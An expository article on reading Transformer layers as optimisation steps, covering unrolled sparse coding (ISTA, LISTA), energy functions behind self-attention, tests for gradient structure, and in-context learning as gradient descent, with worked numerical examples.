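# Transformer layers read as optimisation steps: energy functions, sparse rate reduction and the information bottleneck

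## Transformer layers, objectives and unrolled algorithms

The Transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models and many image systems. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. It splits its input into tokens (word pieces in a text, small square patches in an image), represents each token as a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The layers have the same form, but each has its own weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. After the last layer, a simple map turns the vectors into an answer, such as the next word piece or the name of the object in a photograph.

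Engineers arrived at this design largely by trial and error, and nothing in it explains what a single layer contributes. One line of research offers an explanation by comparing the stack of layers with an algorithm. Many algorithms minimise a function by repeating a small update that lowers it a little each time, and a network also repeats one operation. If a function of the token vectors can be found that decreases from each layer to the next, that function, called the objective, would describe in one formula what the layers do to the tokens. For example, they might pull similar tokens together or set most of their entries to zero. The objective differs from the training loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are and is used to adjust the weights.

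### A layer in formulas

Let $Z=[z_1,\dots,z_n]$ be the $d\times n$ matrix whose columns are the $n$ tokens, each a vector of length $d$. A layer begins with self-attention, the only place where tokens exchange information. An attention head has three $d\times p$ weight matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, with $p$ smaller than $d$, which give each token $z_j$ a query $Q^\top z_j$, a key $K^\top z_j$ and a value $V^\top z_j$. To update token $j$, the head compares the query of $j$ with the key of every token $i$, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one over $i$:

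$$s_{ij}=\frac{(K^\top z_i)^\top (Q^\top z_j)}{\sqrt p},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{r=1}^{n}\exp(s_{rj})}.$$

The softmax converts the scores into weights. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The head's output for token $j$ is $\sum_i a_{ij}V^\top z_i$, a weighted average of the values. Language models that generate text from left to right also set $a_{ij}$ to zero whenever token $i$ comes after token $j$.

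A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and a further $d\times p$ matrix $O_k$ carries the output of head $k$ back to length $d$. With the softmax acting on each column, the attention block is

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Z)=\sum_{k} O_k\,(V_k^\top Z)\,\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt p}\,(K_k^\top Z)^\top(Q_k^\top Z)\Big).$$

Next comes the feed-forward block, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1^\top Z)$, which treats every token separately. Its matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ often have size $d\times 4d$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function such as the ReLU, $\max\{x,0\}$. A residual connection adds the input of each block to its output, so the whole layer reads

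$$Z^{\ell+1/2}=Z^{\ell}+\mathrm{Attn}(Z^{\ell}),\qquad Z^{\ell+1}=Z^{\ell+1/2}+W_2\,\sigma(W_1^\top Z^{\ell+1/2}).$$

The formulas omit layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each token vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This puts all the tokens on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. Learned factors and offsets then scale and shift the entries. Most current models normalise the input of each block but not the residual path.

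Notation varies between papers in this field. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, store tokens as the rows of a matrix $Y$, so their weights multiply from the right and their attention scores are $YW_aY^\top$. Transposing converts between this convention and the one that stores tokens as columns. They also start from a simplified layer, $\mathrm{ReLU}[\operatorname{softmax}(YW_aY^\top)\,YW_f]$, which has a single matrix for the feed-forward block and no residual connection or normalisation. Such simplifications are common, and results about a simplified layer may not hold for the full one.

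### Gradient steps and proximal steps

The residual form, old state plus correction, is also the form of gradient descent. To lower a smooth function $E$, gradient descent repeats

$$z^{t+1}=z^{t}-h\,\nabla E(z^{t}),$$

where the gradient $\nabla E$ points in the direction of steepest increase and $h>0$ is the step size. The step must not be too long. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook from a group at the centre of this research, give the standard argument. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Then $E$ lies nowhere above the quadratic bowl

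$$E(z)+\nabla E(z)^\top(z'-z)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|z'-z\|^2,$$

which touches $E$ at the current point $z$. The bottom of the bowl is exactly the gradient step with $h=1/\beta$. Since $E$ is no higher than the bowl there, $E$ cannot have risen. A much longer step loses this guarantee. The point matters for networks, because a layer does not test its step before taking it; the weights fix the length.

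Some useful objectives have kinks, where the gradient does not exist. The usual example is a penalty on the sum of absolute values, $\lambda\|z\|_1=\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$, which favours vectors with many zeros. For an objective $f+g$, with $f$ smooth and $g$ kinked, one takes a gradient step on $f$ alone and follows it with a proximal step on $g$:

$$z^{t+1}=\operatorname{prox}_{h}\big(z^t-h\nabla f(z^t)\big),\qquad \operatorname{prox}_{h}(v)=\arg\min_{u}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2h}\|u-v\|^2+g(u)\Big].$$

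The proximal step finds a point that is close to $v$ and has a small penalty. In general this means solving a minimisation problem, but for the sparsity penalty the solution is a simple formula. If we also require $u\ge 0$, we can minimise $(u_i-v_i)^2/(2h)+\lambda u_i$ separately for each entry. The derivative is zero at $u_i=v_i-h\lambda$; if that number is negative, the best allowed value is zero. The solution is therefore $\max\{v_i-h\lambda,\,0\}$, a non-negative threshold of size $h\lambda$.

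With a threshold of 0.3, the vector $(0.9,\,0.2,\,-0.4)$ becomes $(0.6,\,0,\,0)$. The large entry shrinks by 0.3, the small one becomes zero because it is below the threshold, and the negative one becomes zero because of the sign constraint. This result minimises the bracket in the proximal step. For $h=1$ and $\lambda=0.3$, the bracket equals 0.325 at $(0.6,0,0)$, compared with 0.41 at $(0.9,0.2,0)$ and 0.505 at the zero vector. Without the sign constraint, the operation is soft thresholding, $\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\max\{|v_i|-h\lambda,0\}$, and the same vector becomes $(0.6,\,0,\,-0.1)$. The non-negative threshold is a ReLU applied after subtracting a constant.

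### Sparse coding and its learned version

Sparse coding describes an input $x$ as a combination of a few items from a large stock. The stock is a dictionary $D$, a matrix whose columns, the atoms, usually outnumber the entries of $x$. The code $a$ lists how much of each atom to use, and solves

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|x-Da\|_2^2+\lambda\|a\|_1.$$

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, applies the two steps just described:

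$$a^{t+1}=\operatorname{soft}_{h\lambda}\!\big(a^t-h\,D^\top(Da^t-x)\big),$$

where $\operatorname{soft}_{h\lambda}$ is soft thresholding. The term $Da^t-x$ is the current reconstruction error; multiplying by $D^\top$ finds which atoms would reduce it. The problem is convex, so with a suitable step size ISTA reaches the global minimum. (Buchanan and colleagues omit the factor ½ from the objective, hence the extra 2 in their version of the step.) They point out how near the formula comes to a residual layer. Both apply a linear map and its reverse and add the result to the old state. In ISTA the non-linear function comes last, outside the sum, while in a residual layer it sits between the two linear maps.

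ISTA can need many iterations, too many for real-time work. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, proposed a shortcut. They rewrote the iteration as

$$a^{t+1}=\operatorname{soft}_{\theta}\big(W_e x+S a^t\big),\qquad W_e=\tfrac1L D^\top,\quad S=I-\tfrac1L D^\top D,\quad \theta=\tfrac{\lambda}{L},$$

with $L$ an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$ and $h=1/L$. In this form, each iteration is a network layer: a linear map followed by a threshold. The matrix $S$ makes the atoms compete. Its entry for two different atoms is minus their inner product, divided by $L$, so when two atoms resemble each other, the use of one suppresses the other. Gregor and LeCun then fixed the number of iterations in advance, stopped computing $W_e$, $S$ and $\theta$ from the dictionary, and learned them from examples. The result is learned ISTA, or LISTA. Writing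 out an algorithm's iterations as layers and learning its parameters in this way is unrolled optimisation.

They trained the network to minimise the squared distance between its output and each example's optimal code $a^*$, which they computed with a slower exact method. On image patches of 10 by 10 pixels, with codes of 100 entries, the average error was 1.50 after one iteration of LISTA and 21 after one iteration of FISTA, a faster variant of ISTA that adds momentum. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA, and 35 when the codes had 400 entries. Approximate codes were also good enough to use. In one test on handwritten digits, a related network, which they unrolled from an algorithm that updates one coordinate at a time, gave a classification error of 1.42 per cent after ten steps, compared with 1.33 per cent for exact codes.

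LISTA truncates ISTA and alters its matrices, yet it outperforms ISTA because it solves an easier problem. It only has to work for inputs that resemble its training data, whereas ISTA has to work for every possible input. But LISTA loses ISTA's convergence guarantee. Gregor and LeCun warn that the network may not converge to the optimal code if it runs for more steps than it had in training. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) treats LISTA as an inexact version of ISTA and cites work on the conditions that the learned weights must meet for the network to handle all sparse codes.

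Later researchers moved further from the algorithm, commonly giving each layer its own weights. Gregor and LeCun had used the same $S$ in every layer, but *Understanding Trainable Sparse Coding via Matrix Factorization* (2016) found shared weights less effective, as did other work of the time. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, a review of the field, describe such departures as slight and credit them with large gains in performance. They also hold that an unrolled network is easier to interpret than an ordinary one, since it remains an algorithm whose parameters training has tuned. That is convincing as long as the matrices keep the relation given by the derivation. Once $W_e$ and $S$ vary freely, there may be no dictionary $D$ that yields both, and the layer may no longer lower any sparse-coding objective. In the version of LISTA in Buchanan and colleagues' textbook, each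 layer has its own dictionary and uses it consistently, so every layer is a true ISTA step, though each for a slightly different objective.

### Two optimisations at once

An unrolled network involves two minimisations, and they are easy to confuse. Yang and colleagues write them as a bilevel problem, one minimisation inside another. With tokens in $Z$, weights $W$, and training inputs $X_1,\dots,X_N$, it reads

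$$Z^*(W,X)=\arg\min_{Z}E(Z;W,X),\qquad W^*=\arg\min_W\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i\big(\psi(Z^*(W,X_i))\big).$$

The inner problem is handled by the forward pass, the computation that takes one input through the layers. The weights stay fixed while each layer updates the tokens with one descent step on $E$. A real network has a fixed number of layers, so it only approximates the minimum $Z^*$. The outer problem is training, which changes the weights to reduce the average loss. The map $\psi$ turns the final tokens into an answer, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Because every step of the forward pass is differentiable, or nearly so, backpropagation through the layers can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Buchanan and colleagues likewise distinguish the short-lived features of one input from the lasting parameters of the network.

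In LISTA, the inner objective is the sparse-coding objective and the outer loss is the distance to the exact codes. *Learned Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2017) mentions a variant trained to minimise the sparse-coding objective itself, so the inner and outer objectives are the same. An image classifier's loss, by contrast, depends on the label it produces and does not directly reward lowering $E$ in a layer. If $E$ does fall, this must be due to the form of the layer or to some indirect benefit to classification.

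### From sparse codes to Transformers

After 2010, unrolling spread quickly through signal and image processing. Monga and colleagues list compressive sensing (recovering a signal from few measurements) and deblurring among its applications. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, were a natural next step. LeCun's group at the Courant Institute had noticed that a dictionary for separate patches is redundant because it stores the same edge detector once for each position in the patch. Using the dictionary's atoms as convolution filters removes this repetition. Yi Ma's group later obtained convolutions from an objective by requiring ReduNet, a network of unrolled gradient steps, to ignore shifts of its input.

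Transformers took longer to interpret this way because attention makes each token's update depend on all the others, and a single objective has to account for both the attention and feed-forward blocks, which are quite dissimilar. Researchers have tried three families of objective. The first consists of energy functions, which assign a number to a configuration of token vectors, typically based on how close the vectors are to one another. Yang, Huang and Wipf's paper takes this approach. The second consists of coding rates, which estimate how many bits are needed to store the tokens to a given precision. Coding rates underlie CRATE, a Transformer-like network that Yang, Li and colleagues enlarged and modified in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024). In CRATE, attention compresses the tokens and an ISTA step replaces the feed-forward block.

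The remaining family, the information bottleneck, uses mutual information. The mutual information of two random variables, $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$, is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$, where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero if the variables are independent. An information-bottleneck objective favours representations that have little mutual information with the input and much with a target, such as the correct label. Mutual information is defined for a probability distribution, so anyone who derives a layer from it must first decide which quantities are random, whereas energies and coding rates can be computed from a single matrix $Z$.

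## What it means for a layer to be an optimisation step

The statement that a Transformer layer is an optimisation step can mean at least four things:

- Design: someone derived the network from an algorithm.
- Equivalence: a layer of an ordinary Transformer computes exactly a descent step on some function.
- Descent: in a trained network, a stated quantity falls from each layer to the next.
- Explanation: the network works because that quantity falls.

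Papers in this field often slide from one claim to another, although each needs its own evidence.

A derivation is enough to support the design claim. LISTA qualifies because its layers can be derived step by step from ISTA. But a derivation does not establish what the layers do after training. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, point out that Transformers built from descent algorithms do not descend steadily once trained, because nothing guarantees that the learned weights meet the conditions for descent, and because training adds an outer minimisation that the architecture does not account for. A design claim can also be quite loose. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) treats the attention and feed-forward blocks as "learned negative-gradient oracles" of a surrogate energy, and replaces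 gradient descent with other optimisers to obtain new architectures. This is a reasonable recipe, and one can judge it by how well the new networks perform, whether or not the trained blocks output negative gradients.

Showing that a layer is equivalent to an optimisation step requires a proof and a check that real weights satisfy the proof's conditions. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (Ren, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax attention takes one gradient step on a free energy if the value matrix is a multiple of the matrix that computes the scores and the vectors involved all have the same length. The paper adds that value matrices in practice are usually less constrained, which may let a network find a better optimisation path. The theorem does not cover such networks.

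Establishing descent requires measuring the quantity in trained networks on many inputs. Testing the explanatory claim also requires changing how the quantity falls, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and seeing whether performance changes. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues did roughly this with the training loss. They first trained an ordinary 24-layer RoBERTa, a text model, to classify film reviews. Its loss stayed high until the last few layers, with a spike at the nineteenth. They then trained a version in which every layer had to reduce the expected loss by a set fraction. This version was about as accurate on ordinary reviews and more accurate when they added noise to the token vectors. In this case, steady descent made the model more robust but was not necessary for classifying well.

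### Why an objective is cheap

Suppose the tokens of one input pass through the states $Z^0,Z^1,\dots,Z^L$, all different. Define

$$E(Z^\ell)=L-\ell,$$

and let $E$ be zero everywhere else. This function falls by one at every layer, whatever the network does, even if its weights are random. Nor does it help to demand a smooth function. A smooth function can have any chosen height and slope at each of finitely many points, so we can build $E$ such that every layer takes an exact gradient step on it. The same trick works for a million inputs if no state occurs twice.

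A function constructed after the runs to match them only describes those runs and can't be used to predict what the layers will do on the next input. The claim that layers lower an objective is informative only if the objective is fixed in advance and then decreases on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

Even a quantity that meets this standard may be uninteresting. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that activations in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, grow in magnitude from layer to layer, so $-\tfrac12\|z\|^2$ tends to fall, where $z$ is the activation vector. But a gradient descent step of size $h$ on that function would only stretch the vector from $z$ to $(1+h)z$, and a layer does more than that.

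### A layer that lowers nothing

For some layers no objective exists at all. Take a token with two entries and a layer that rotates it by 90 degrees:

$$(1,0)\to(0,1)\to(-1,0)\to(0,-1)\to(1,0).$$

After four steps the vector returns to its starting point, $(1,0)$. If a function $E$ fell at each step, $E(1,0)$ would have to be lower than itself. So no function, however irregular, can fall at every step.

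A Transformer can contain such a layer. With only one token $z$, the attention weight is 1, so the attention block adds $Mz$, where $M=\sum_k O_kV_k^\top$. The layer is exactly this rotation if it has no normalisation, $M$ equals the rotation matrix minus the identity, and the feed-forward block outputs zero.

Smaller rotations show why the same objective must fall for every input. Suppose each of 30 layers rotates the vector by one degree. No run returns to its starting point, so some function falls at every step of any single run. But if 360 inputs are spaced one degree apart on a circle, each layer moves every input to the position of the next. $E$ would then have to fall 360 times around the circle and still end at its original value, which is impossible.

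*Transformer Dynamics* also found rotational structures in Llama's residual stream that resemble unstable periodic orbits. These rotations do not rule out an objective that decreases from layer to layer. The vectors grow as they turn, so their path may be closer to a spiral than to a circle, and a function can keep decreasing along a spiral.

### The symmetric-Jacobian test

There is a general test for whether an update is a gradient step. Let $u(z)$ be what the layer adds to $z$. If $u=-h\nabla E$ for a smooth function $E$, then

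$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial z_j}=-h\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial z_j\,\partial z_i}=\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial z_i},$$

because the order of differentiation does not matter. The matrix of these partial derivatives, the Jacobian of $u$, must therefore be symmetric. One unequal pair of entries rules out every possible $E$. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric at every point of the space, a suitable $E$ exists. For the 90-degree rotation, the Jacobian of the update is

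$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\ 1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which fails.

In image processing, Romano, Elad and Milanfar built successful image-recovery algorithms around a denoiser $f$, treating $x-f(x)$ as the gradient of a penalty on the image $x$. Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, proved that no penalty has this gradient if the Jacobian $J$ of $f$ is asymmetric. They then measured the asymmetry of common denoisers as $\|J-J^\top\|^2/\|J\|^2$, which ranges from 0 to 4. It was zero up to rounding error for a wavelet method, 0.017 for the neural network DnCNN, 1.22 for the widely used BM3D and 1.50 for a median filter. In a run with the median filter, the algorithm converged to a point where the supposed gradient was zero, but the cost it was meant to minimise did not decrease along the way. The algorithms still recover images very well, so good performance is weak evidence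 that an algorithm is decreasing its stated objective.

Whether attention passes the test depends on its weights. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, show that a softmax head that updates one token while the others stay fixed passes if its value matrix and query-key matrix are both multiples of the identity, but not for arbitrary weights. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) assumes a symmetric interaction matrix, which learned weights need not have. Yang and colleagues list asymmetric weights among the problems they leave largely unsolved.

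A symmetric Jacobian is neither sufficient nor necessary for descent. The layer that maps $z$ to $-z$ has a symmetric Jacobian and takes a gradient step of size 1 on $\|z\|^2$. But no function can decrease at every layer, because the step is so long that two layers return the vector to where it started. A layer that rotates $z$ by 30 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth has an asymmetric Jacobian, yet it lowers $\|z\|^2$ every time, though not in the direction of steepest descent.

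The direction of steepest descent depends on how one measures distance. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (Bethencourt de León and Holm, 2026) defines the gradient under a metric given by a positive-definite matrix $G(z)$ as $G(z)^{-1}\nabla E(z)$, which is the ordinary gradient when $G$ is the identity. Any direction in which $E$ falls equals $-G^{-1}\nabla E$ for some positive-definite $G$, so if the metric may be chosen afterwards, "gradient step" means no more than "short step that lowers $E$". The metric, like the objective, therefore has to be fixed beforehand. *YuriiFormer* (2026) derives attention as a gradient step on an interaction energy, using a suitable metric and two learned transformations that modify the gradient. An unrestricted learned matrix can turn a direction that lowers the energy into one that raises it, so the derivation alone does not show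 that a trained layer lowers the energy.

Bethencourt de León and Holm avoid the symmetry requirement on the query-key matrix by adding variables. In their equations, the attention weights move gradually towards the softmax values and the tokens have momenta. The total energy of this larger system dissipates. An ordinary Transformer computes the softmax at once and has no momenta, so their energy law applies to a modified Transformer.

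### Layers with different weights

So far the function $E$ has been the same at every layer. In most Transformers, however, each layer has its own weights, so if the energy depends on the weights, it can also differ between layers. For example, suppose odd layers take a gradient step of size 1 on $\tfrac12(z-1)^2$ and even layers take the same size step on $\tfrac12(z+1)^2$. Odd layers move any $z$ to 1, and even layers move it to $-1$. Each layer minimises its own energy exactly, but the state keeps alternating between 1 and $-1$, so no single function of $z$ can decrease at every layer.

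A proof that each layer takes a descent step is therefore a statement about many functions, and it implies nothing about the whole stack unless something connects them. One way to connect them is to share weights across layers. Smart and colleagues need tied weights to read several layers as repeated descent on one energy, and Ren and colleagues mention looped Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, as the case in which the energy acts like one fixed regularisation term. A second way is to choose a quantity that does not contain the layer's weights and measure it throughout the network. A third is for all the layers to work on the same problem and differ only in details of the algorithm, such as the step size. The best-documented example of the third comes from a separate line of research.

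### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given a few English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, the model may supply the French, although its weights have not changed. Several groups have proposed that the forward pass does this by gradient descent. This proposal resembles the one about energies and coding rates, but the objective is the error of a small implicit model on the examples in the prompt. An energy or a coding rate measures how the token vectors are arranged, and is defined even for a prompt without examples.

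von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, give an explicit construction. The prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, and the implicit model is linear, $y=Wx$. Its loss and one gradient step are

$$L(W)=\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2,\qquad \Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N(Wx_i-y_i)x_i^\top .$$

The layer changes the data and never stores $W$. Subtracting $\Delta W x_j$ from each target $y_j$ leaves the same errors as adding $\Delta W$ to the weights. Linear attention, which omits the softmax, can do this subtraction in one step. Each token holds a pair $(x_j,y_j)$. The keys and queries pick out the $x$ part, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value of token $i$ is its current error $Wx_i-y_i$. The output matrix multiplies the score-weighted sum of the values by $\eta/N$, which gives exactly $-\Delta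 Wx_j$.

For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query $x=3$, and start from $W=0$ with $\eta=0.4$. The scores are 3 and 6, and the values are $-2$ and $-4$. Their weighted sum is $-30$, and multiplying by $\eta/N=0.2$ gives $-6$. Changing the sign gives the prediction 6, which is correct because $y=2x$. One well-chosen step reaches the solution when there is a single input variable, but usually leaves some error in higher dimensions.

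To test whether training finds such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, mostly with ten examples and ten input variables. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best step size. After correcting for scale, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the loss stayed the same. The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. Because the objective and the constructed weights were written down before training, these results are strong evidence that a trained layer of this kind is equivalent to a gradient step on this kind of task.

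Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss. Matching five layers with separate weights required ten parameters, a step size and one other for each layer. These layers have different weights but work on the same problem, which the prompt fixes. The agreement was weaker with softmax attention and layer normalisation. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained models mesa-optimisers, meaning optimisers that emerge inside a learned network, and expect the mechanism to account for only part of in-context learning. Theory supports the restricted result. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved that the optimal one-layer model for such tasks takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient.

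### Do pretrained language models do this?

These small networks learned only from regression problems, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that showing that some weights make a Transformer perform gradient descent does not show that pretraining produces such weights. They looked in LLaMA-7B, an earlier model from Meta, for evidence that pretraining does produce them.

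One argument against the idea that real models implement von Oswald's construction compares the weights. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, but LLaMA's actual matrices are far denser. This argument is weak, because a change of coordinates can make a sparse matrix dense without altering what the layer computes.

A stronger test is whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order cannot affect the result. Shen and colleagues put eight examples into ten different orders and found that LLaMA's predictions varied considerably, and more than they did after fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two common training methods. This rules out the simple batch version, but not one adapted to models that process text from left to right,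 where later examples cannot influence how earlier ones are processed.

Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of prompting and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on the same one to eight examples that it otherwise received in the prompt, adjusting either all the weights or the value matrix of a single layer. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. These results are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence against descent on a hidden internal model, since nobody knows which parameters would form it, and the paper leaves that question open.

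Later work has mostly extended what Transformers can do. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) constructs Transformers that run gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-symbol prediction. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) moves from linear regression to classification. *Learning without training* (2025) still describes implicit gradient descent as a prominent hypothesis, and notes that work on standard Transformers has largely used prompts of input-output pairs.

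Some layers are designed to run an optimiser. Each layer of *MesaNet* (2025) runs an iterative solver on a least-squares problem formed from the preceding tokens. In models with 400 million parameters, training with fewer than 30 solver steps raised the validation loss slightly, and training with only five raised it substantially. Claims that optimisation explains what a layer does need this kind of intervention, but this one was on a layer designed to optimise, not an ordinary transformer layer.

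Experiments by Smart and colleagues connect the two lines of research. Each prompt contains clean vectors from an unknown distribution and one noisy vector to restore, with no input-output pairs. They trained a single attention layer on this task with vectors drawn from random subspaces, spheres or clusters. Its two weight matrices became approximately multiples of the identity. For linear attention on subspaces, the product of the two multiples was 0.327, where theory gives 1/3. With softmax attention, a layer with weights of this form takes exactly one gradient step on an energy function of the noisy vector, and the clean vectors determine where that energy is low. Taking more steps can make the estimate worse, because the vector may move to a distant minimum that no longer depends on where it started, losing the information in the noisy input.

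## Energy functions whose descent produces self-attention

In the denoising experiment of Smart and colleagues, the energy measures how well one noisy vector agrees with a fixed set of clean vectors. Energies of this kind began as models of memory. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns as low points of an energy. If the network starts from a damaged pattern and lowers its energy by changing its state, it usually ends at the stored pattern most like the starting point. Self-attention is close to this, except that its stored patterns also change.

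### Attention to fixed patterns

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the model to vectors of real numbers. Let the columns $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of $X$ be the stored patterns and $\xi$ the current state. Apart from constants, their energy is

$$E(\xi)=-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\,x_i^\top\xi)+\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2 .$$

The first term is low when $\xi$ has a large inner product with at least one pattern, and $\beta>0$ controls how much the best match dominates the others. The second term prevents $\xi$ from growing without limit.

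The first term is concave, so it lies below each of its tangents. Replacing it by its tangent at the current state gives a quadratic bowl that touches $E$ there and lies nowhere below it. The bottom of the bowl is

$$\xi^{\text{new}}=X\operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi),$$

and by the argument used earlier for gradient descent, the energy cannot have risen. The update is also an ordinary gradient step of size 1, because $\nabla E(\xi)=\xi-X\operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi)$.

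With two stored patterns, the numbers $+1$ and $-1$, the update becomes $\xi\to\tanh(\beta\xi)$. For $\beta=4$, a state that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.964 and then to 0.999, so the network retrieves the pattern $+1$. For $\beta=1$, even a state that starts at $+1$ moves to 0.762, 0.642 and 0.566, and approaches 0, the average of the two patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which the state settles near the average of a few similar patterns. They prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension. They also prove that one update is enough to retrieve a well-separated pattern, which matters for the comparison with a Transformer because a Transformer runs each layer only once. In trained models, they found that heads in the first layers mostly average over all tokens, while heads in higher layers average over subsets.

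The update is the attention formula, with $\xi$ as the query and the patterns as both keys and values. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) gives the exact conditions, which are a single head and projection matrices that are all the identity. But this is cross-attention, in which the query comes from one set of vectors and the keys and values come from another. To get self-attention, Ramsauer and colleagues use the tokens both as queries and as stored patterns. That reproduces the formula for one layer, but the energy argument no longer applies, because it assumes that $X$ stays fixed. Self-attention updates every token at once, so each token has a different energy function by the next layer.

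### A joint energy for all the tokens

Yang and colleagues looked for a single function that depends on all the tokens and decreases when all the tokens move. They name four obstacles: the interactions among tokens, the difference between the attention and feed-forward blocks, the non-linear function in the feed-forward block, and asymmetric weight matrices. They offer at least partial solutions to all but the asymmetry.

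Their energy for attention is

$$E_1(Z)=\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n\rho\big(\tfrac12\|z_i-z_j\|^2\big)+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n\|z_i\|^2,\qquad \rho(u)=-e^{-u}.$$

Each pair of tokens contributes $-1$ to the double sum if the two coincide and almost 0 if they are far apart. The energy therefore falls when tokens that are already fairly close move closer together.

The derivation again puts a simpler function on top of the energy and takes a step on that, a method known as majorisation-minimisation. Consider only the double sum for now. Since $\rho$ is concave, its tangent lies above it, and the slope of the tangent at the current distance between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

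$$\gamma_{ij}=\exp\big(-\tfrac12\|z_i-z_j\|^2\big).$$

Using the tangent for every pair gives the upper bound $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\|z_i-z_j\|^2$ plus a constant, where the $\gamma_{ij}$ keep their current values. This is the energy of a system of springs that join every pair of tokens, with stiffer springs between nearby tokens. The gradient of the bound with respect to $z_i$ is $2\sum_j\gamma_{ij}(z_i-z_j)$. If token $i$ takes a gradient step of size $1/(2\sum_j\gamma_{ij})$, it moves to

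$$z_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_j\gamma_{ij}z_j}{\sum_j\gamma_{ij}}=\frac{\sum_j b_j\exp(z_i^\top z_j)\,z_j}{\sum_j b_j\exp(z_i^\top z_j)},\qquad b_j=\exp\big(-\tfrac12\|z_j\|^2\big).$$

Expanding the square in $\gamma_{ij}$ and cancelling the factor that depends only on $z_i$ gives the second form. If all the token vectors have the same length, as they do after layer normalisation without learned factors, the $b_j$ cancel too, leaving softmax attention. Statisticians call the same iteration blurring mean shift, a clustering method that repeatedly moves each data point to a weighted average of its neighbours.

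A shorter step moves the token part of the way, to $(1-\alpha)z_i+\alpha\bar z_i$, where $\bar z_i$ is the weighted average and $0<\alpha\le1$. This introduces a residual connection into the derivation. A real layer adds the average to the full old vector, giving $z_i+\bar z_i$. This is twice the result for $\alpha=\tfrac12$, and normalisation removes the factor of two.

Other choices of $\rho$ lead to other kinds of attention. With $\rho(u)=\log(u+2)$, the weight of a token at squared distance $r^2$ is proportional to $1/(r^2/2+2)$. Yang and colleagues expect this version to keep tokens more distinct, because bringing nearby tokens closer together lowers the energy less.

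### Two tokens

Take two tokens with a single entry each, $+1$ and $-1$. For the token at $+1$, the inner products are 1 with itself and $-1$ with the other token, so the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the token moves to the weighted average of the two tokens, 0.762. By symmetry, the other token moves to $-0.762$. In general, tokens at $\pm a$ move to $\pm a\tanh(a^2)$.

| Updates | Tokens | $E_1$ | Double sum only |
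|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | −1.27 | −2.27 |
| 1 | ±0.762 | −2.05 | −2.63 |
| 2 | ±0.398 | −3.30 | −3.46 |
| 3 | ±0.063 | −3.98 | −3.98 |

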